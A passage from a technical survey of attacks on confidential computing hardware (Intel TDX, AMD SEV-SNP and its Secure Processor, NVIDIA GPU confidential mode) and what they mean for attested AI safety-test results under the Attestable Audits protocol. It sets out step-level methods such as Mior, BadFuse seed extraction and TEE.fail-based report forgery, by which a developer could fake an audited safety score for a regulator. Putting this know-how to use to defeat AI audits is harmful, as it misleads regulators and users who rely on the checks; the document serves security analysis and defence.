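TDX's four runtime registers do not prevent the forgery, because the attacker's software can add the same values the legitimate software would have added. A verifier normally trusts these registers because the launch measurement identifies the firmware that first writes to them, but in this attack the launch measurement is false.

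This attack works in both integrity modes. Cryptographic integrity prevents one VM from tampering with memory encrypted under another VM's key, which is what a cloud customer needs, but here the attacker's VM changes data under its own key. Cryptographic integrity therefore doesn't protect a regulator who is checking the developer's safety test. The developer could run a program that prints any score the developer chooses, give it the measurement of the agreed testing program, and obtain a quote that passes every check. The quote would also correctly report that the machine is up to date.

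### Where DDRop applies and what it needs

DDRop targets servers with DDR5 memory. According to The Hacker News, it works against server SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, in each case by making the processor use stale encrypted data. De Meulemeester and colleagues report the forged attestation on TDX. This gives SEV-SNP users little reassurance, because Battering RAM forged SEV-SNP measurements on DDR4 and AMD's DDR5 servers also lack freshness protection.

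The defences against ciphertext side channels, including AMD's ciphertext hiding, would not help, because DDRop does not need to read any ciphertext.

The attacker must control the hypervisor and the BIOS, and needs physical access to the machine once, for a few minutes. After that, the attack runs entirely from software. De Meulemeester and colleagues list several ways to get physical access. A technician or contractor could fit the interposer in the data centre, someone could plant it while the server or its memory is in transit, or a government could compel the operator to grant access.

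Unlike forgeries made with a stolen PCK, each false report must be produced on a server with an interposer fitted, while the attacker tampers with that server's page tables. This limits how far one attack can spread but makes the forgery harder to trace. Intel has no stolen key to revoke, and a regulator who accepts reports only from a list of known processors would still accept the false one. An inspector could find the interposer by opening the server, unless the developer had already removed it.

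## Attacks on the AMD security processor and its keys

Battering RAM and DDRop use a device on the memory bus to falsify a measurement. On AMD servers, an attacker can also do this by attacking the AMD Secure Processor, the small core that measures each confidential VM and signs its attestation reports. Most of these attacks work entirely in software. The attacker can either steal the Secure Processor's secrets and forge reports without it, or control what it reads and writes in memory and make it sign false reports.

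### What the Secure Processor does

The Secure Processor is an ARM Cortex-A5 microcontroller on the same chip as the main cores. (Researchers often call it the PSP, after its old name, Platform Security Processor.) It runs its own firmware and starts before the main cores do. According to Asad and colleagues, it has four jobs in SEV-SNP:

- generating a separate memory encryption key for each confidential VM
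- keeping an encrypted record of each VM, the guest context page, which holds that key, the VM's measurement and its policy, such as whether it allows debugging
- carrying out the commands that launch, activate and move VMs
- signing attestation reports with a key derived from the chip's fuses.

Software on the main cores cannot read the Secure Processor's internal memory at any privilege level. But the guest context pages and the Reverse Map Table, SEV-SNP's record of page ownership, are in the server's ordinary memory. The whole system has only one such table, according to AMD's specification (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). Its entries protect the guests' pages, the guest context pages and the table itself, so an attacker who corrupts the table may gain access to all three.

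### How the signing key depends on the firmware version

The first versions of SEV signed reports with one permanent key per chip. In 2019 Buhren and colleagues showed that an attacker could install old firmware with a known bug, use the bug to extract the key, and forge reports for any firmware version. AMD designed the VCEK, a signing key that changes with each firmware version, to prevent this.

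Each chip has a secret 256-bit root seed in its fuses. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe how the chip turns it into a seed for each firmware version. In simplified form:

seed(255) = root seed

seed(v − 1) = hash(seed(v))

For example, firmware with security version 20 receives a value based on seed(20), which the chip reaches after 235 hashes. An attacker who takes over that firmware can keep hashing to get the seeds for versions 19, 18 and below. To get seed(21), the attacker would have to reverse the hash, which is infeasible. The chip repeats this process for the bootloader, the SEV firmware and the microcode, which each have their own version number.

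This protection fails if someone steals the root seed, because the thief can calculate the seed for every version. AMD's key service supplies a certificate for each chip at each firmware version. The thief can request the certificate for the latest version, calculate the matching private key and use that key to sign a report. The report will pass every check even if the chip runs firmware from 2021 or is switched off.

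### The 2021 voltage glitch

Buhren and colleagues were also the first to extract the root seed, in 2021. According to Shen and Qin, the team sent its own commands over the bus that controls the processor's voltage, much as VoltPillager did on Intel machines. This disturbed the Secure Processor while its boot ROM, the permanent code it runs first, was checking the signature on the next piece of firmware.

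The faulty check let the team load its own firmware, labelled as version 255. The chip performs no hashes for version 255, so it gave that firmware the equivalent of the root seed. The attack worked on processors from Zen 1 to Zen 3, which introduced SEV-SNP. It normally requires opening the server's case.

### Extracting the seed with software

In 2026 Shen and Qin extracted the root seed from an EPYC 7413, an AMD Zen 3 "Milan" server processor, without opening the machine. They combined two attacks, MilanLaunchy and BadFuse.

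MilanLaunchy takes over the Secure Processor as it starts. The boot ROM loads the bootloader from a flash chip on the motherboard, and anyone who controls the server can rewrite that chip through the remote-management controller. AMD encrypts and signs the bootloader, but on Milan it signed the encrypted version instead of the decrypted one. An attacker can therefore change the decryption key, which changes the code that runs but leaves the signature valid.

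Decrypting the code with a wrong key normally produces noise, but the attacker can try keys until the first four bytes form one useful instruction. This takes about 2^32 attempts, or a few minutes. One instruction is enough because it can jump to a longer program that the attacker has already placed in the Secure Processor's memory. Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors also check a hash of the decrypted code, which prevents the attack.

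MilanLaunchy alone cannot forge an up-to-date attestation report. It works only with the oldest bootloader, so the chip supplies only the seed for the lowest version, as AMD intended in the VCEK design.

BadFuse builds from there to recover the root seed. After the boot ROM reads the seed from the fuses, it blocks further reads until the machine loses power, but it does not block writes. Shen and Qin found two ways to exploit the unblocked writes.

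The simpler attack uses an undocumented feature that lets the chip accept firmware signed with a custom key. The attacker writes the hash of their own public key into the fuses reserved for it, then signs firmware labelled as version 255. As in the 2021 attack, the chip gives that firmware the equivalent of the root seed.

The other method recovers the seed one bit at a time. A fuse can change from 0 to 1 but never back. The attacker writes a 1 to one bit of the seed, restarts the machine and looks at the VCEK. If the VCEK has changed, the bit used to be 0. If it hasn't, the bit was already 1. For a toy seed of 1001, the attack would go like this:

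| Bit written | Seed before | Seed after | VCEK changes? | Original bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| first | 1001 | 1001 | no | 1 |
| second | 1001 | 1101 | yes | 0 |
| third | 1101 | 1111 | yes | 0 |
| fourth | 1111 | 1111 | no | 1 |

Recovering a real seed takes 256 restarts and leaves every bit of the seed in the chip set to 1. The chip can then no longer produce signatures that match AMD's certificates, but the attacker can use the original seed to sign without the chip. AMD had designed error checks that would have detected the altered seed, but they were switched off.

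### Whether an update can repair Milan

*MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (AMD, May 12, 2026) calls MilanLaunchy a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and says it is not possible on modern firmware. That is accurate for a machine that stays on modern firmware, but Milan has no mechanism to stop the machine's owner, who is the developer in the safety-test example, from reinstalling the old bootloader.

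AMD's public notice covers only MilanLaunchy. Shen and Qin reported BadFuse to AMD on April 8, 2026. They quote AMD's April 29 reply, in which an internal expert saw no need for action because BadFuse depends on MilanLaunchy, a previously disclosed vulnerability.

The reply does not address the stolen seed. An update moves the chip to a new VCEK, but someone with the root seed can calculate that one too. AMD cannot change the boot ROM in chips it has already sold or replace the seeds in their fuses. Shen and Qin propose write-protecting the seed's fuses, making error checks mandatory and removing the custom-key feature. These changes would mainly help future processors.

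AMD could revoke the chip's certificates, but only if it learned of the theft. The VLEK, the alternative signing key for cloud providers, is no safer, because the chip uses the VCEK to receive it securely. A regulator can recognise a Milan report by its certificates, since AMD signs each processor family's keys with a different intermediate key. Refusing all reports from Milan is the safest policy, but it would exclude many servers run by honest operators.

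Nobody has published a way to extract the root seed from Zen 4 or Zen 5 processors, but their Secure Processors have had other flaws. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) disclosed in August that an attacker with physical access might be able to run their own code on the Secure Processor in every generation from Zen 3 to Zen 5. AMD fixed this even though it falls outside the threat model, and lists a platform-information bit that identifies fixed machines. On Milan, the update did not raise the bootloader's version number, so a verifier that checks only that number could not tell fixed machines from unfixed ones.

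### RMPocalypse

An attacker who cannot steal the Secure Processor's keys can still interfere with its work. The best opportunity comes at start-up, when the processor fills the Reverse Map Table. The table is supposed to be protected by its own entries, but these do not exist yet, a problem Schlüter and Shinde (2025) call a Catch-22 in *RMPocalypse*.

AMD addressed this by having the Secure Processor fill the table while other safeguards keep the main cores away from it. Schlüter and Shinde found gaps in these safeguards that let a hostile hypervisor write to the table during set-up. A single write was enough to break SEV-SNP's guarantees on every processor generation that supports it.

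SecurityWeek's *RMPocalypse* describes the flaw, CVE-2025-0033, as a race condition with a severity score of 6.0 out of 10. AMD published its bulletin on October 13, 2025, and released fixes, according to Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020*.

### Redirecting the Secure Processor's memory requests

In 2026, researchers from ETH Zurich published four more attacks on the connections between the Secure Processor and memory. AMD's Infinity Fabric is the network inside the processor that carries requests between the cores, the Secure Processor, memory and attached devices. The host's firmware and hypervisor control many of the fabric's settings, although SEV-SNP treats both as hostile.

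Fabricked exploits how the Infinity Fabric routes requests. Some addresses refer to memory, and others are reserved for devices, which software controls by reading and writing those addresses. When the Secure Processor sends a request meant for memory, the fabric first checks whether the address matches any device rule. An attacker can therefore add a device rule that covers the Reverse Map Table. The Secure Processor's writes then never reach the table in memory, which stays full of zeros.

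Tom's Hardware reports that Fabricked succeeds every time, without physical access or any code inside the victim's VM. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) attributes the flaw to the Secure Processor's firmware, which did not check that the routing settings were locked. It also lists the minimum versions that a verifier should look for in an attestation report. For Zen 5 servers, the SNP firmware version must be at least 5. Milan reports must also show a particular mitigation bit.

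BreakFAST uses components inside the processor whose addresses the hypervisor can move to overlap with ordinary memory. When the Secure Processor tries to access that memory, its request reaches the component instead. The Secure Processor sends such requests with high privileges even for tasks that don't need them, so a hypervisor can use it to access these components with higher privileges than the hypervisor has.

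In the Staleus attack, the Secure Processor ignores the CPU's caches and may read old data. According to the researchers' summary, which pipogipo (2026) reposted as *Third Interconnect Attack to Break AMD SEV-SNP*, the Secure Processor can also write a new value to memory while a CPU cache still holds a different one. When the cache later empties, its value overwrites the new one. The researchers used this to forge parts of a guest context page and switch on debug mode in a VM that had passed attestation, which let the hypervisor read and write the VM's memory.

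AMD rates the severity of Staleus at 4.0 out of 10 and says it affects fourth- and fifth-generation EPYC processors and requires precise timing. AMD describes the danger as lost updates and corrupted data, but the researchers obtained full access to a VM's memory. According to XCA, the researchers' website for these attacks, Staleus does not apply to Intel TDX because TDX does not rely on a separate security processor.

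### Mior

Mior became public in November 2026. Like Fabricked, it diverts the Secure Processor's writes while the processor fills the Reverse Map Table, but it sends them to a device that can store and return them. The Hacker News reports that the team used a graphics card. The team believes that the Secure Processor reads the table back to check it, so writes that disappeared would cause an error.

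The attack works as follows:

1. The attacker modifies the server's BIOS so that it leaves the processor's memory-routing settings unlocked.
2. Before SEV-SNP starts, the attacker changes the routing so that the Secure Processor's requests for part of the table go to the graphics card's memory.
3. The Secure Processor writes the table's entries. If it reads them back, the card returns the correct values, and start-up finishes without an error.
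4. In the server's main memory, part of the real table remains unset, including the entry that should protect the table itself.
5. The hypervisor can now rewrite the table's protections.

In one experiment, the team turned on debug mode in a confidential VM that had started with it off. The Secure Processor then accepted debug commands for that VM, which let the team read and change all of the VM's memory. The attack succeeded in all 1,000 attempts, so its failure rate on the test machine is probably below 0.3%.

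In another experiment, the team copied a harmless VM's measurement into a malicious VM. The malicious VM's attestation reports then described the harmless software. For the developer's safety test, this has the same effect as DDRop's forged measurement, but the developer doesn't need an interposer.

Both experiments worked with ciphertext hiding on, since that feature does not ensure that the Secure Processor has filled the Reverse Map Table correctly.

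To carry out Mior, an attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, as well as a device in one of the server's PCIe slots. Servers that run large AI models usually have graphics cards in these slots already. Controlling the BIOS is harder if the manufacturer has locked the processor to its own signed BIOS, but according to Shen and Qin, most motherboard manufacturers leave that lock unconfigured. AMD's threat model treats the BIOS as untrusted, so SEV-SNP is supposed to withstand Mior.

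The team ran Mior on only one processor, a Zen 5 EPYC 9135. It considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected but lacked the equipment to change the BIOS on those machines. The flaw is separate from Fabricked, and The Hacker News reports that Mior worked on firmware from before and after the Fabricked fix.

AMD lists SEV firmware for Mior dated August 12, 2026. It planned to send platform firmware to server makers in December and to fix embedded chips later. Mior's details became public before the platform firmware was due. For Fabricked and Staleus, AMD had sent server makers the main EPYC fixes by mid-December 2025, months before it published its notices in April and June 2026.

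### Repairable flaws and interposers

AMD can fix the start-up attacks because they depend on settings that its firmware can lock or check. It can also raise the firmware's version number so that verifiers can recognise a fixed machine from its attestation report. An interposer leaves the firmware unchanged, and AMD plans no mitigation for interposers on DDR5 memory. A regulator can therefore require newer firmware to guard against Fabricked, but has to control or inspect the hardware to guard against Battering RAM or DDRop.

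The start-up attacks are easier to use than interposers, though, until AMD finds and fixes the flaws behind them. An attacker who controls a cloud provider's host software and BIOS could run them remotely on many servers, but someone has to fit an interposer to each machine by hand. AMD also fixes the flaws one at a time. Researchers published five attacks on the Secure Processor's use of memory between October 2025 and November 2026, and the fix for Fabricked did not stop Mior.

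On Milan, requiring newer firmware is unreliable protection even against flaws that AMD has fixed. A verifier checks for the RMPocalypse or Fabricked fixes by reading the version numbers and mitigation bits in a machine's attestation report. Anyone who has extracted a Milan chip's root seed can put any values there and sign them with the matching key.

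## Attacks on GPU confidential computing

The developer's safety test depends on NVIDIA's protections as well as Intel's or AMD's. Researchers have found several ways to learn what an NVIDIA GPU is doing, but they ran most of their experiments without its confidential mode. The most damaging attack on GPU confidential computing went through the CPU, using a stolen Intel key to pass NVIDIA's attestation for work that ran with no protection.

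### How a GPU joins a confidential VM

In NVIDIA's design, the hypervisor assigns a whole GPU to one confidential VM, where NVIDIA's driver controls it. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that the design should prevent the host from reading or changing the VM's code and data, and interposers on the PCIe and DDR buses from leaking them.

The PCIe bus connects the CPU to the GPU. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) cites an earlier attack, Hermes, that reconstructed a neural network without loss just by recording unencrypted PCIe traffic. The DDR bus connects the CPU to the host's memory, which NVIDIA relies on the CPU maker to encrypt. Intel and AMD never promised to protect that bus against interposers, and TEE.fail read secrets from it about two months after NVIDIA last updated its white paper.

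The CPU does not let the GPU read the VM's private memory, so data reach the GPU in stages:

1. When the VM starts, the driver and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive session keys from it.
2. The driver encrypts the data and copies the ciphertext to a staging buffer, which NVIDIA calls a bounce buffer, in memory that the host can read.
3. The GPU fetches the ciphertext, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into its own protected memory.
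4. Results return the same way, with the GPU encrypting and the driver decrypting.

The encryption on the CPU–GPU link is stronger than server memory encryption, which lacks protection against replay. It mixes a counter into every message, so repeated data do not produce repeated ciphertext. Each side also keeps its own count, so the GPU can detect replayed messages. If an attacker records message 5 and sends it again when the GPU expects message 8, the GPU decrypts it with the counter value for message 8, and the integrity check fails.

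Most of the GPU's memory forms a protected region that the host cannot read. Once a program on the GPU uses this region, the hardware stops it from accessing memory outside it. Confidential mode also turns off the performance counters and the debugging port, and limits the server's remote-management controller to basic health data. NVIDIA offers a variant for developers that keeps the encryption but turns the counters back on, so a verifier should check which mode the GPU is in.

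*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2026) describes how the GPU derives its own attestation key from a secret in its fuses and from measurements of its firmware. The GPU uses the key to sign a report with 64 measurement records. Software inside the confidential VM checks the report and uses NVIDIA's online service to check whether any of the certificates have been revoked. If every check passes, the VM's owner can mark the GPU as ready for work. The records don't cover the model or the testing program, so a verifier still needs the CPU's report for those.

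### What NVIDIA encrypts on Hopper and Blackwell

Published accounts disagree about how much of this system NVIDIA encrypts. Jain and colleagues describe the links between GPUs as encrypted in confidential mode, without distinguishing between generations. According to NVIDIA's white paper, data cross NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, unencrypted on Hopper but encrypted on Blackwell.

A confidential VM can use several Hopper GPUs only on a particular eight-GPU server, and it has to take all eight. Gu and colleagues raise the possibility that someone who tapped NVLink or its switches could read or change the data passing between the GPUs. They did not test this because their server did not yet support the eight-GPU mode.

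NVIDIA reportedly left NVLink unencrypted on Hopper for performance. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the slowdown from confidential mode on Blackwell B200 GPUs. A well-configured language model slowed by about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight. Training on eight GPUs slowed by 10 to 13%, entirely because traffic between the GPUs was encrypted.

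Sources disagree about whether data in GPU memory is encrypted. Asad and Grunseid write that a model's weights stay encrypted there, but they measured speed and assumed the security claims were true. Jain and colleagues write that the hardware controls access to the memory but stores the weights unencrypted. Gu and colleagues also write that code and data must be in plaintext in GPU memory while the GPU works on them.

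Nertney and Mandakolathur never state plainly whether GPU memory is encrypted. They mention keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", which suggests that it is. But in their account of the data path, the GPU decrypts data before processing it, and they describe no later step that encrypts it again for storage. It is safer to assume that both generations block access to GPU memory but leave its contents unencrypted.

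| | Hopper | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic between CPU and GPU | encrypted | encrypted |
| Traffic between GPUs | not encrypted | encrypted |
| GPU memory | closed to the host, probably not encrypted | closed to the host, probably not encrypted |
| GPUs in one confidential VM | one, or all eight on certain servers | up to eight |

Reading GPU memory directly would be much harder than fitting an interposer to a server's memory module. The GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is inside the same package as the processor, and an attacker who opened the package to probe it would probably destroy the chip. NVIDIA excludes such sophisticated physical attacks from its threat model.

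### The IBM and Ohio State study

NVIDIA publishes only an outline of how confidential mode works, and most of the GPU's firmware and the CUDA software that runs programs on it is closed source. Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, worked out the rest by adding logging to NVIDIA's open-source drivers and giving CUDA a modified copy of the encryption library OpenSSL that recorded every call. They then compared the results with NVIDIA's patents.

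The study used a server with AMD SEV-SNP processors and an H100 in confidential mode. The attacker is a hostile host that controls the machine but does not share the GPU. Most other research on GPU leaks did not use confidential mode.

The driver and the GPU derive 44 session keys: six for the GPU's control processor, six for its security processor, and 32 for the engines that copy data. Different keys protect different routes, so the team had to examine each route separately.

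It also tested the firewall around the GPU's control registers, which a host can normally read and change through a 16 MB window of addresses. Reading the whole window four bytes at a time took about 4.2 million reads. About 333,000 of them (7.94%) returned a non-zero value with confidential mode off, compared with only 1,042 with it on. NVIDIA has not published what those remaining registers do or why the host needs them.

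Reads returned zero 99.78% of the time. In slides for a 2026 conference talk, Gu and colleagues describe this as hiding 99.78% of the control registers, but many of the addresses that returned zero may never have held a register.

The team found six routes between the confidential VM and the GPU:

| Route | What NVIDIA protects | What the host can still see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Commands to the control processor | encrypts the contents | reads the queue's headers and can change its position markers |
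| Data transfers through the control processor | encrypts the data | can tell large transfers from small ones by timing |
| Reports of memory errors | encrypts the reports | sees when a new error arrives |
| Memory shared between CPU and GPU | signs the set-up commands and encrypts later ones | reads and can change the set-up queue and its completion signals |
| Wiping of GPU memory | signs the commands | reads the commands and can change the completion signals |
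| CUDA programs and their data | unknown | unknown |

The clearest leak is in the command route. The driver and the GPU keep a list of the memory pages they use for their queues, and the first entry in the list is the list's own address. The host can therefore find the list by scanning memory for a page whose first value equals the page's address. From the list, the host can locate the queue headers, which are unencrypted. One header field gives the number of pieces in a command, which often reveals the command's type.

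The headers also contain the markers that show which command comes next. The host cannot forge a command without the session key, but it might make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder genuine ones by moving the markers. Gu and colleagues call this a partial loss of integrity. They demonstrated the leak by printing the exposed memory, but do not report using it to change a program's result.

The timing leak is coarser. Over the life of one VM, the team recorded 4,394 transfers through the control processor. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, while 4,096-byte transfers took noticeably longer.

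The gap in memory wiping arises because the GPU's security processor can decrypt data but not encrypt it. When it finishes wiping a block, it writes an unprotected signal to memory the host controls. A hostile host might fake this signal so that the driver treats secrets as erased when they are not. Signatures would still stop the host from changing the wiping commands.

The sixth route matters most to a developer or regulator because it carries the prompts, the weights and the program. The team saw the CUDA software collect encryption keys for this route but could not see how the software used them, so it had to reason from what NVIDIA would need to encrypt. The team found no flaw in the route but could not confirm that it is sound.

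Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team. Their paper includes no reply from NVIDIA and no information on whether the company plans to encrypt the exposed headers and signals.

### Leaks between users of one GPU

NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides one GPU into up to seven partitions, each with its own processors, memory and portion of the L2 cache. Users in different partitions share no cache, so the cache attacks used on CPUs should not work between them. *Behind Bars*, by Gu, Levine and colleagues, tests whether this is true on the H100.

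They confirmed that one user cannot push another's data out of the cache, but found that memory barriers in one partition still affect the others. A memory barrier makes a processor finish its earlier memory operations before it starts later ones. When a program in one partition issues a barrier, the GPU acts on it in every partition's share of the cache. During a simple test program, NVIDIA's profiler counted fewer than 1,000 barriers when the neighbouring partition was idle and up to 194,000 when the neighbour issued them continuously.

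Turning off the profiler does not stop the leak, because an attacker can still detect the barriers by timing its own memory reads. The timing of most reads varies too much for this, but the team found one type of load instruction with very steady timing. These loads ran about 0.7% slower when the neighbouring partition was starting kernels, the programs that run on a GPU.

Every kernel start triggers barriers, and language models start a great many kernels. One run of GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small language model, started about 19,000. The rhythm depends on the model's structure and on how many tokens it writes, which allowed two attacks:

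- The team recorded 300 three-second timing traces for each of 20 language models and trained a classifier on them. It identified the model in use with an F1 score, which combines missed and false identifications, of 94.28%.
- For GPT-Neo 1.3B, the team could tell the exact number of tokens in a reply 97.4% of the time, for replies of 30 to 100 tokens.

The second attack works well only if the victim handles one prompt at a time. If the victim handles several at once, the attacker sees a set of reply lengths but cannot match them to prompts. Other busy partitions also add noise. Two more workloads cut the rate at which cooperating programs could signal to each other from 1.57 kilobits per second to between 0.77 and 0.93.

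Confidential mode was off in all these experiments because NVIDIA had not yet released a driver that combined it with partitioning. Nertney and Mandakolathur list only configurations in which a confidential VM has whole GPUs to itself, so an attacker has no neighbouring partition to work from. The leak will become relevant if NVIDIA lets confidential VMs share a GPU, as the second version of MIG was meant to allow. The team reported the leak to NVIDIA on June 30, 2025. NVIDIA acknowledged the report, asked on July 25 for a three-month embargo on publication, and lifted the embargo on October 13.

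GPUs without partitions can also leak information between users who take turns on them. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, by Kim, Lim and colleagues, measured how long the GPU spent on another user's work before returning to the attacker's, and used these timings to identify which of 20 neural networks the other user was training, with an average F1 score of 94.40%. The attack requires a shared GPU and ran on three GPU generations that lack confidential mode.

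### Leaks between separate GPUs

Giving each customer a whole GPU removes the shared cache, but the GPUs in a server still share other hardware. *NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) studied NVLink on P100 and V100 GPUs, which are older than Hopper and have no confidential mode. The attacker had its own GPU, linked to the victim's.

When both GPUs used the same link, the attacker's transfers slowed in step with the victim's traffic. On a two-GPU cloud machine, the attacker could use this timing alone to identify which of 18 applications the victim was running, with an F1 score of 96.77%. On a machine with eight GPUs, the score fell to 73.41% because the traffic spread over more links.

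The attack also worked between virtual machines (VMs). The team rented a four-GPU server from Google's cloud and split it into two VMs with two GPUs each. The attacker read the NVLink performance counters on its own GPU, which still reflected the victim's traffic. It could not use timing because the VMs could not send traffic over each other's links. NVIDIA had restricted these counters in newer drivers, but a cloud customer could install an older one. Using the counters, the team identified which of 50 animated characters the victim was drawing, with an F1 score of 88.57%.

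Hopper's eight-GPU confidential mode prevents this attack because no other customer's GPU is on the same NVLink network. Blackwell's NVLink encryption is a less certain defence, because *NVBleed* used only the volume and timing of traffic, which encryption does not hide. Zhang and colleagues tested neither Hopper nor Blackwell.

A second shared resource is the host's memory. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* that two GPUs can leak information to each other through it even when no NVLink connects them. The attacker's GPU repeatedly reads its own buffer in host memory and times each read. The reads slow down when the victim's GPU writes to host memory.

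The delay depends more on how many different pages the victim writes to than on how much data it writes. Before a GPU can reach a page, the server must look up the page's address in tables that are also in host memory. Writing to more pages requires more lookups, which compete with the attacker's reads. Switching off this address translation removed the signal, and switching it back on restored it.

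The attack works only if the attacker's and victim's GPUs use the same memory controller. On a two-processor server where a read normally took 845 nanoseconds, a victim on the attacker's controller added 336 nanoseconds, while a victim on the other controller added 0.3 nanoseconds.

The team used the delays to measure how long a language model spent on each reply. When the attack could separate one request from the next, it ranked replies by length almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99). It separated them in six of nine trials with the larger models. The delays sometimes also revealed whether a model had refused a request, because some models refuse in a sentence or two. This worked well on a small Qwen model and less reliably on a larger one, and it failed on Mistral-7B, which answered prohibited prompts at full length.

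The attack needs a victim that writes steadily to host memory, for example because its model does not fit on the GPU. It did no better than chance in four configurations against an unmodified production system built on the serving software vLLM, which writes in short bursts.

Song and colleagues did not use confidential mode, but one of their results suggests that it might protect against the attack. Ordinary transfers through a staging buffer gave no useful signal, and confidential mode sends everything through staging buffers. On Blackwell, NVIDIA plans to replace these buffers with direct encrypted access to the VM's memory, which is faster but might restore the signal.

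Confidential mode also restricts some of the GPU's timers to make timing attacks harder. This would not stop an attacker on another GPU, because that GPU need not be in confidential mode. Asad and Grunseid could also still use the GPU's global timer, which the attack relies on, in confidential mode.

| Study | Attacker's position | Confidential mode | What leaked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues (IBM and Ohio State) | host, not sharing the GPU | on | command headers, transfer sizes, completion signals |
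| *Behind Bars* | another partition of the same GPU | off | which model is running, length of replies |
| Kim and colleagues | same GPU, taking turns | not available | which model is training, websites visited |
| Zhang and colleagues | separate GPU on NVLink | not available | which application is running |
| Song and colleagues | separate GPU, same memory controller | not used | length of replies, sometimes refusals |

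### Rowhammer on GPU memory

Rowhammer changes information, unlike the attacks above, which all read it. In this attack, a program accesses the same rows of memory cells so often that the electrical disturbance flips bits in neighbouring rows. On a GPU, a flipped bit could corrupt a model's weights or the tables that keep users' memory apart.

Researchers first developed Rowhammer against ordinary computer memory and later extended it to GPUs, most recently with GPUBreach in 2026. The GPU attacks target GDDR, which is used on graphics and workstation cards, as Song and colleagues also note. The H100 and B200 use HBM, which is built differently, so bit flips in GDDR do not show that these GPUs are vulnerable. The attacker also normally has to run code on the same GPU, which another customer cannot do when a confidential VM has that GPU to itself.

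### Reaching the GPU through its host

None of these experiments took a model's weights or an attestation key from a GPU in confidential mode. In attacks on the host, however, researchers have read the memory of confidential VMs, falsified their measurements and stolen the keys that certify their attestation reports. Gu and colleagues treat the confidential VM as part of the GPU's trusted computing base, because it holds all the sensitive code and data before they reach the GPU and fully controls the GPU's settings.

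The VM also holds the session keys. An attacker who used DDRop or Mior to switch on the VM's debug mode could copy the keys from its memory and decrypt all traffic between the CPU and the GPU. The attacker could also read the weights before the driver encrypts them, which would be simpler.

The encryption also runs on the CPU. Asad and Grunseid traced it to OpenSSL, running on one ordinary processor core for each GPU. They counted 17,505 calls to OpenSSL's decryption code during a transfer of 8.25 GiB from the GPU to the VM. The GPU's session keys are therefore used on the same cores that the attacks on confidential VMs target. TEE.fail extracted signing keys from OpenSSL inside an SEV-SNP guest, but that does not prove that the GPU's session keys leak in the same way.

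### A genuine GPU report from another computer

TEE.fail also defeated GPU attestation without attacking a GPU. Chuang and colleagues had already stolen a Provisioning Certification Key from an Intel server by reading its memory bus. In outline, a forger with that key can proceed as follows:

1. The forger obtains an attestation report from a real NVIDIA GPU in some other computer.
2. The forger writes a TDX quote that describes an approved confidential VM, includes the GPU's report in it, and signs it with a key certified by the stolen one.
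3. The forger runs the workload on an ordinary machine with no TEE.
4. The verifier checks the quote and the GPU's report, and both pass.

The GPU's report in this attack is true. It comes from a real GPU with approved firmware, as NVIDIA's certificates confirm. But the report doesn't show which confidential VM is using the GPU. Only the CPU's quote shows that, so if the quote is false, there is no evidence that the GPU is connected to the workload.

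A nonce shows that the GPU signed its report recently, but it does not prevent this forgery. The forger can forward the verifier's nonce to the other computer and return the signed report.

Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on two applications built with Phala's dstack toolkit. One hosts Jupyter notebooks, which are documents containing runnable code, and the other is a front end for a language model.

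NVIDIA can do little about this by itself. Nobody stole the GPU's key, so NVIDIA has no compromised key to revoke, and if it blocked that GPU, the forger could get a report from another GPU. Only Intel can revoke the stolen CPU key. Blackwell's planned direct connection would not help either. It would let the CPU's firmware check the GPU before admitting it to the VM, but a remote verifier would still learn the result from the CPU's quote, which the forger can fake.

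An attacker with DDRop or Mior would not need a second computer. They could start a confidential VM with software of their choice, give it the measurement of an approved VM, and attach a real GPU in confidential mode. The GPU's report would be genuine and come from the right machine, so even a perfect link between the CPU and GPU would not reveal that the VM was running different software.

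## What these attacks mean for an attested safety result

Researchers have already designed systems to let a developer prove a test result without revealing the model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes one in enough detail to show where each kind of attack would compromise it.

### The Attestable Audits protocol

The protocol involves a developer, an auditor who supplies the test, and users who later rely on the result. The auditor agrees the test program and questions with a regulator beforehand. The audit then runs as follows:

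1. A TEE starts from a public software image and generates a new pair of keys. It publishes an attestation report that contains the public key.
2. The developer checks the report and encrypts the model so that only this TEE can read it.
3. The auditor checks the same report and sends the test program and questions in the same way.
4. The TEE decrypts everything and runs the test in a sandbox, which stops the model and the test program from interfering with the TEE's own software.
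5. The test program gives one overall score. The TEE hashes the model, and separately hashes the test program together with its questions.
6. The TEE obtains a second attestation report, which ties the two hashes to the score. It publishes the report and the score in a transparency log, a public record whose past entries nobody can quietly change, and shuts down.

The TEE vendor's key signs both reports. The developer and the auditor sign nothing, so the result depends entirely on the hardware and the public software image.

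Step 6 of the paper's pseudocode passes the two hashes to the attestation function but leaves out the score, although according to the text the report covers all three. If someone implemented the pseudocode as written, the developer could publish any score next to a genuine report.

When users later talk to the model, a second TEE downloads the audit report from the log and includes it in its own attestation report. It then loads the model and stops if the model's hash differs from the audited one. With each answer, the user receives a report that covers the hash of the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit score. A user who gets a dangerous answer can take that report to the regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

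The developer can also have a TEE quantise the model first, storing its weights less precisely so that it fits in less memory. The TEE attests that the smaller model came from the full one. This attestation does not prove that the two behave alike, though in one comparison the 4-bit version gave toxic answers to 12 of 500 prompts and the 8-bit version to 11.

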